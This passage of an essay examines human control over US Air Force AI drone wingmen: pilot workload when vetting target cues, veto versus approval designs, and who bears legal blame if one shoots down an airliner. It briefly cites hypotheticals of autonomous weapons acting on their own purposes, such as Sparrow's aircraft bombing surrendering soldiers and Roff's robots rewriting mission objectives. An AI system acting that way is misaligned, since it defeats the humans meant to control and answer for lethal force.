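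Enemark's evidence from combat is Patriot, the system behind the friendly-fire losses of 2003. Writing about Patriot's friendly-fire incidents generally, Enemark says that operators failed to override the system when it misidentified friendly aircraft as enemy ones, probably because they trusted it too much. That explanation is uncertain because it concerns what the operators were thinking, but the incidents do show that people who can override a system may not do so.

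How far this carries over to CCAs is debatable. The pilot is in a worse position than a Patriot crew, because the pilot has to fly a jet while deciding. Software has improved enormously since 2003, so a CCA may well make fewer identification errors. But fewer errors could make the remaining ones harder to catch, because a pilot who has seen 200 correct cues in a row has little reason to study the next one.

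Better training and cockpit displays would help, but Enemark expects their benefits to reach a limit eventually. Enemark rejects the more radical remedy of linking pilots' brains to the drones, because an enemy might treat a captured pilot with an implant as a continuing threat, and a pilot linked so closely to the software might no longer think to override it.

Even pilots who control no drones have little room for calm deliberation, as M. L. Cummings, a professor of robotics and former US Navy fighter pilot, argued in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2019). A pilot releasing a weapon has to get the aircraft to the right point, watch for surface-to-air missiles and look out for civilians, all under heavy stress. Cummings questions whether this is meaningful human control, and suggests that for some targets the more meaningful decision is the final approval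 of the target. On that view, CCAs would worsen a problem that air forces already have.

### Fifteen cues a minute

In this invented example with invented numbers, one pilot supervises five CCAs. Every 20 seconds, each aircraft sends a target cue, a message that it has classified something as an enemy bomber. The pilot needs 10 seconds to check a cue properly.

If five aircraft each send three cues a minute, the pilot gets 15 cues, which take 150 seconds to check at 10 seconds each. A pilot who only checked cues, and did not fly, could check six in a minute. One of the 15 cues is a civilian airliner. If the pilot checks them in random order, the chance of reaching the airliner within the minute is 40 percent. Checking one minute of cues from two CCAs would take the full minute, and from eight it would take four minutes.

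If the pilot must approve each shot, the aircraft don't fire on the nine unchecked cues, and the airliner is safe unless the pilot approves an attack on it. But any real bombers among the nine keep coming, which puts pressure on the pilot to hurry. At four seconds a cue, the pilot can look at all 15, but four seconds may not be long enough to notice that something is wrong. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional human rights hearing in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". Mysyshyn was speaking of AI in targeting generally, and she questioned whether someone supervising several systems could recognize a bad recommendation quickly enough to stop it.

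Now suppose the pilot may only veto. Unchecked cues then count as approved, so the CCAs fire on all nine of them, and there is a 60 percent chance that the airliner is among them, even though the pilot is as fast and the software as accurate as before. Designers could make unreviewed cues lapse, but the pilot would then have to approve each shot again, losing the speed that made a veto attractive.

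Alternatively, a commander could approve a zone in advance, with orders to attack any bomber inside it. Nobody would then need to spend 150 seconds checking cues, but there would be no last chance to notice the airliner unless the pilot was also watching, which would bring back the problem with vetoes. More would depend on the planning. An officer with an hour to spare, a map of civil air routes and some means of keeping traffic out may judge the danger better than a pilot with 10 seconds. But that judgment can become outdated, and it will not account for an airliner that changes course to avoid a storm. Roff and Moyes could perhaps accept such a zone if it were small, if the search were short enough to count as one attack, and if the planner's information were still current.

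The arithmetic is crude. If the five CCAs are all looking at the same three objects, they should merge their reports, leaving the pilot only three cues, which take 30 seconds to check. Software could also screen out anything that broadcasts an airliner's identity. These filters would probably help the pilot more than faster reflexes would, but the pilot would have to trust them too.

### Whether wingmen cost a pilot time or save it

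Davit Khachatryan, an expert in international law, thinks that CCAs could give pilots more time to judge. He makes this argument about Fury specifically in the Lieber Institute's *Clarity and Consequence* (2025). A wingman flying ahead draws the enemy's missiles, sees further than the crewed jet can and takes over chores such as navigation. Instead of dodging missiles, the pilot can compare sensor readings, look for civilians and call off the attack if something seems wrong.

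The law of war requires attackers to take feasible precautions, such as verifying a target and canceling an attack when doubts arise, and their decisions are judged by the information reasonably available at the time. If CCAs supply more information and more time, pilots will be legally expected to use both, and a mistake that would once have been excusable may count as a failure of diligence.

Khachatryan concedes that CCAs may not improve precautions, because pilots may defer to a wingman's cues, especially after it has served them well, and jamming or deception could corrupt its data without anyone noticing. He wants those who claim the benefit to prove it in realistic trials, with jamming, decoys, civilian traffic and poor GPS, in which pilots must verify targets and abort missions while supervising the wingmen. He also wants guarantees about how fast an override reaches the aircraft,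 and tests in which the system deliberately misidentifies something, such as labeling an airliner a bomber, to see how the pilot responds.

The Air Force's own acquisition staff are less confident about the extra time. Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, the military deputy in the service's top acquisition office, told a conference on 1 December 2026 that a "massive cognitive load" was "literally overwhelming" operators. He was speaking generally at that point, but he went on to discuss CCAs, and Trevithick reported the next day that he had warned "we risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected". Because Cropsey does not oppose the program, his remarks are strong evidence for Enemark's premise and for the view that the Air Force has not yet solved the problem.

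Cropsey's solution is a simpler interface. He compared the ideal one to a smartphone, complex inside and obvious to use, and said that choosing what to shoot should be "a largely intuitive decision" for the person in the fight. Roff and Moyes also ask for clear and intuitive design. But a simple display has to omit some information, possibly including the unusual speed or heading that would have identified the airliner. Cropsey also wants faster decisions, so operators may use some of the time that good design saves to take more shots rather than to consider each one more carefully.

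### Who creates the time pressure

Kendall went further than wanting speed in his best-known remark on the subject, made at the Reagan Forum in December 2023: "If the human being is in the loop, you will lose." He said people could supervise the AI, but a side that tried to intervene would also lose. If he is right, the veto in the example is worth very little, because using it means defeat. A pilot who can watch but dares not intervene does not meet Roff and Moyes's requirement for timely intervention, unless some other system provides it.

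Kendall's prediction is most plausible in a close dogfight, where fractions of a second matter, and less plausible for a long-range shot at a bomber that sensors have been following for several minutes. It is also compatible with his later promise of meaningful human control if people exercise most of that control before the fight, by choosing the zone, the targets and the required certainty. Reconciling the two this way would depend heavily on his gray space.

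Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN discussions that June, treats speed as a legal issue. Which precautions are feasible depends on the circumstances, but the group argues that an attacker cannot create time pressure and then use it as an excuse. It wants the speed and scale of military AI to stay within "the cognitive capacities of users".

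As an example of what happens otherwise, the group cites press reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that listed suspected militants in Gaza. Intelligence officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name, often confirming only that the target was male. One officer described himself as a rubber stamp. The hypothetical pilot would have half as much time for each decision while also flying an aircraft.

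The briefing covers AI that advises people on targets and expressly excludes autonomous weapons. Its reasoning therefore applies much better to a CCA that sends cues to a pilot for approval than to one that selects bombers to attack on its own. Where the pilot approves targets, an air force that had given one pilot five aircraft and 15 cues a minute could not excuse the loss of the airliner by saying the pilot was busy.

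In a real fight, both the enemy and the Air Force would affect how quickly a pilot has to make decisions. Kendall could fairly answer that the enemy sets the pace, since an incoming missile may leave a pilot 10 seconds whatever the Air Force has decided. But the Air Force chooses how many aircraft each pilot must supervise, and it can make that choice in peacetime, after as many trials as it wants.

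## Who answers for an unlawful strike

Suppose that a CCA sent to shoot down bombers mistakes an airliner for one and destroys it. Critics warn of an accountability gap, in which a weapon causes unlawful harm and nobody can fairly be blamed. Robert Sparrow argued on moral grounds in 2007 that autonomous weapons in general would create this gap, and Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic argued the same on legal grounds in 2015.

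### Why there may be nobody to punish

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) starts from the premise that a war can be fought justly only if somebody is answerable for the people it kills, whose relatives deserve to know who decided and why. He imagines an AI-directed aircraft that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers, for reasons of its own, and asks who should be put on trial.

Sparrow argues that no one can fairly be held responsible when a weapon that chooses its own targets strikes unlawfully. Its programmers may have warned buyers that it could attack the wrong target, and if it learns from experience, it will do things they could neither predict nor control. The officer who sent it can be held responsible as long as its errors are like those of an artillery shell that lands wide, but once it really chooses its own targets, the officer would be punished for the machine's choice. Punishing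 the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer in a way that people find morally compelling. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control and too immature to be blamed. He concludes that using the weapons in war would be unethical.

Today's CCAs probably fall short of that. Software that mistakes an Airbus for a bomber has made an error and has no motives of its own, and Sparrow accepts that the weapons that existed when he wrote were still comparable to artillery. He also thinks that having a human approve each shot avoids the problem for a while, though he expected militaries to abandon this as air combat got faster. But he questions whether even a pilot who approves every shot can be held responsible if the AI that sorts radar contacts into friend and foe gets one wrong and the pilot acts on it.

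Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) bases its legal case on the rule that a crime requires both a forbidden act and a guilty mind. A machine can commit the act but is incapable of a guilty mind, and international courts generally try only human beings. The people around the machine may not have intended to kill civilians, known that the machine was about to do so, or been able to stop it. The report excludes weapons whose operator can effectively review and veto specific targets, so its argument covers a CCA that attacks without human supervision, and a supervised one only if the supervision is ineffective.

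The usual military answer is to blame the commander. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders answer for crimes by their subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. In *Command Responsibility and Lethal Autonomous Robots* (2011), Heather Roff argued that a commander has neither the knowledge nor the control this requires when the subordinate is a learning machine. Sparrow thinks we could still blame the commander, though it would be unfair, but Roff thinks the doctrine does not allow it at all. She also rejects strict liability, which would make commanders answer without any fault, because she thinks it would ruin the doctrine for everyone else. Her scenario, in which robots rewrite their own mission objectives, differs greatly from a CCA with a faulty target classifier.

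### The pilot and the commander

The closest precedent is Iran Air Flight 655, which the US cruiser Vincennes shot down over the Persian Gulf in July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried the computerized Aegis air defense system, but its crew, who mistook the airliner for an F-14, made the decision to fire.

A strike like this is not automatically unlawful. Khachatryan points out in his Lieber Institute article that the law on precautions requires diligence, not success. If everyone involved took all feasible care, the deaths may be a terrible but lawful mistake. Roff worries about this outcome, and New America's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable* (2015) quotes her as saying, "Suddenly everything becomes an accident."

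A pilot who believed the target was a bomber did not intend to kill civilians, and Human Rights Watch argues that without that intent there is normally no war crime. The murder provision of the US War Crimes Act also requires intent in most cases. Under ordinary military law, however, a court-martial can convict someone of dereliction of duty through neglect, or of negligent homicide. Prosecutors would have to show that a reasonable pilot, with the same display and the same few seconds to decide, would have held fire or called off the attack. Their case would be strong if the pilot dismissed a warning, but weak if the pilot never got to the warning because eight other cues were waiting.

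A reprimand or the loss of a command requires less proof. In 2015 a US gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 of its members but prosecuted none, saying they had not known it was a hospital. The airliner's pilot might well face similar discipline. The families probably could not sue the pilot, because US law shields government employees from most personal suits over their work.

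The commander who set the search area and the rules would be guilty of a war crime if they knowingly sent the CCA to attack civilians. Otherwise, prosecutors might turn to command responsibility, which can hold commanders liable for subordinates' crimes they failed to prevent or punish. This doctrine could apply if the pilot committed a crime, but not if only the software erred, because then no subordinate has committed one. Human Rights Watch adds that a commander may have had no warning of the error and no means of stopping it, and that nobody can punish a machine afterward.

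The group also asks whether an error by one machine puts commanders on notice about every machine with the same software. For CCAs it surely should. A commander who learned that one aircraft had tagged an airliner as a bomber, and still sent the others out unchanged, could hardly plead ignorance. For the first error, a charge of dereliction seems more promising than command responsibility, for example if the commander never looked at a map of civil air routes.

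### The tester, the designer and the manufacturer

A tester who faked results could face criminal charges. A tester who honestly missed a rare failure has probably committed no offense, and even a careless tester might face only discipline. If someone sued the government over how it tested the aircraft, the government could invoke its immunity for policy judgments, which probably covers at least some choices about testing.

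Software designers are even harder to hold criminally responsible, unless they meant the aircraft to attack civilians. Many people write the code, and Human Rights Watch expects programmers and operators to blame one another. Stop Killer Robots' *Military and killer robots* adds that investigators may struggle to tell a software fault from enemy tampering. In practice, victims' families would sue the company.

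In 2015 Human Rights Watch described two legal protections that made suits against weapons manufacturers nearly hopeless. The first comes from *Boyle*, a 1988 Supreme Court case about a Marine pilot who drowned in a helicopter whose escape hatch opened outward, as the government contract required. Under *Boyle*, a manufacturer is not liable for a design if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the company disclosed the dangers it knew of. The second protection covers combat. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit that relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 had brought against the makers of Aegis over its design.

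Contractors' protection from lawsuits over combat activities is now much narrower. In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), a soldier sued a contractor whose employee, a Taliban operative, blew himself up at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. Lower courts dismissed the suit because it arose from combat activities. In April the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that this was not enough to dismiss it, and that a contractor gets no such protection for conduct the government neither ordered nor authorized. The majority also noted that *Boyle* would generally not protect the maker of a stock product, or of a product whose specifications did not address the alleged defect.

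For a CCA, much would now depend on who made the faulty choice. If the Air Force specified how certain the software must be before it labels a contact a bomber, and the company complied and disclosed the error rate, the company is probably safe. If the company chose its own training data and left out a common type of airliner, a suit is more likely to succeed. But *Hencely* concerned services on a base, and no court has applied it to an autonomous weapon. Congress could also restore broader protection, an option listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026).

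The families would still have to prove a defect. Human Rights Watch notes that courts have been reluctant to treat faulty software as a manufacturing defect. It also notes that civilian deaths do not prove a malfunction, because the law of war permits some incidental deaths. That second point is weaker here because the airliner was the target. Secrecy may be the bigger obstacle. In 2024 an Air Force spokesperson told Breaking Defense that even the list of companies supplying the CCA's autonomy software was classified.

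### What the United States would owe

A state that breaks international law owes reparation for the harm, whether or not any individual is guilty. Human Rights Watch concedes that assigning this responsibility to the country using the weapon would be relatively easy. The accountability gap it describes concerns people and companies.

Victims may still be unable to collect compensation. In the Flight 655 case, the Ninth Circuit held that the US government was immune because the claim arose from combat, even though Congress had never declared war. The judges wrote that the result would have been the same if the crew had shot down the airliner deliberately. They reasoned that Congress did not want troops worrying about lawsuits while making life-or-death decisions.

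That leaves the victims dependent on their own government. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice, and *U.S.S. Vincennes (CG 49) Shootdown of Iran Air Flight #655* (McCarthy, 1991) analyzes the case at length. The two countries settled in 1996, almost eight years after the attack, and the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability.

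Governments could compensate victims faster by not requiring proof of fault, as some do for vaccine injuries. Human Rights Watch considered this and found it inadequate because it would assign no blame and do little to deter unlawful strikes. Families might reasonably want the money even if nobody is held responsible.

### Kendall's unanswered question

Frank Kendall, who had worked as a human rights lawyer before he ran the Air Force, told Breaking Defense in July 2024 that the law-of-war rules were clear and that the hard part was "who do you hold accountable". He listed the person who used the weapon, the designer, the tester and somebody in the chain of command, and said there needed to be a discussion about how to hold people responsible.

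The Pentagon holds that people who authorize, direct or operate a weapon remain responsible for it. In 2026 it told NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of any AI tool lies with "the human operator and the chain of command", not with the software. That covers two of Kendall's four candidates but leaves out the designer and the tester, and it does not explain how to divide the blame between a pilot and a general. The Senate committee's draft defense bill is no more specific. According to Liang, it would require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It is not publicly known whether the Air Force has set the clearer standard that Kendall wanted.

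### Whether the gap is new

Several philosophers think the Pentagon is broadly right. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the chain of command already provides a way to divide responsibility for what these weapons do. Royakkers and Olsthoorn, in *Lethal Military Robots*, argue that commanders typically remain responsible even when a robot acts autonomously.

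Their argument is persuasive in the case of the airliner. People bought the CCA, certified it and drew its search area. If any of them knew that the software confused airliners with bombers, or would have known after a decent test, they are to blame for taking the risk. Being unable to predict what the aircraft will do is no excuse, because sending out an armed machine you cannot predict is reckless. If nobody could have known, the deaths were an accident, like those caused by a guided missile with a hidden fault.

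Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war. He objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible, so the disagreement is partly about how often an inquiry would find nobody to hold responsible, and CCAs have no combat record from which to judge. The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus finds that some of the usual objections do not distinguish autonomous weapons from established ones, but he still regards the unpredictability of autonomous weapons as a problem.

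Flight 655 supports the skeptics, because people identified the target and fired, yet the families still lost in court. This suggests that immunity in combat accounts for much of the gap. But investigators could at least question the crew about what they had seen and believed, and nobody could give that account if a CCA had picked the target alone.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a sufficiently senior person accept "blank check" responsibility in advance. This partly addresses Sparrow's worry about fairness, since the officer would have volunteered. Such an agreement could justify a forced resignation, much as navies remove captains whose ships run aground, but not prison, because agreeing to take the blame does not make anyone guilty.

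### Better records and a more exposed pilot

If CCAs raise the care expected of pilots, as Khachatryan argues, pilots will face more blame, not less. He calls this the "accountability paradox". Investigators would ask whether the pilot understood the software's confidence levels and whether anyone overrode a doubtful label. He also thinks that supervising a CCA resembles the "effective control" that command responsibility requires and that Roff and Human Rights Watch say is missing. He does not claim that this would make the pilot criminally liable for the machine's behavior.

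He wants tamper-evident records of every engagement so that such an inquiry can work. They would include the software version and settings, the sensor data sent to the pilot, the times of cues and warnings, any overrides or hesitations and, where relevant, the estimates of civilian harm shown on the display. He believes these records would protect pilots from unfair conclusions and keep responsibility traceable to people.

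Records would certainly help with evidence. Engineers could rerun the same software on the same data to see whether it classifies the airliner as a bomber every time. If it does, attention shifts to the people who built and tested it. But the engineers would need everything the CCA's own sensors recorded, and Khachatryan's list mentions only what reached the pilot. A rerun might also show that the software fails without showing why. Human Rights Watch warns that some AI reaches its results in ways that people cannot follow. Even complete records would not remove the government's immunity, or prove intent if nobody had any.

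The records could also make the pilot look guiltier than the facts warrant. A log might show the false bomber cue at 14:02:10, a warning about a degraded sensor at 14:02:14 and the missile launch at 14:02:20, with no override. Those entries alone would suggest that the pilot had 10 seconds to act and did nothing. If the log also showed 14 other cues in the same minute, the pilot's failure would look much more like the result of a staffing decision. To find out who approved five aircraft per pilot, investigators would need planning documents and test reports, which a cockpit recorder would not hold.
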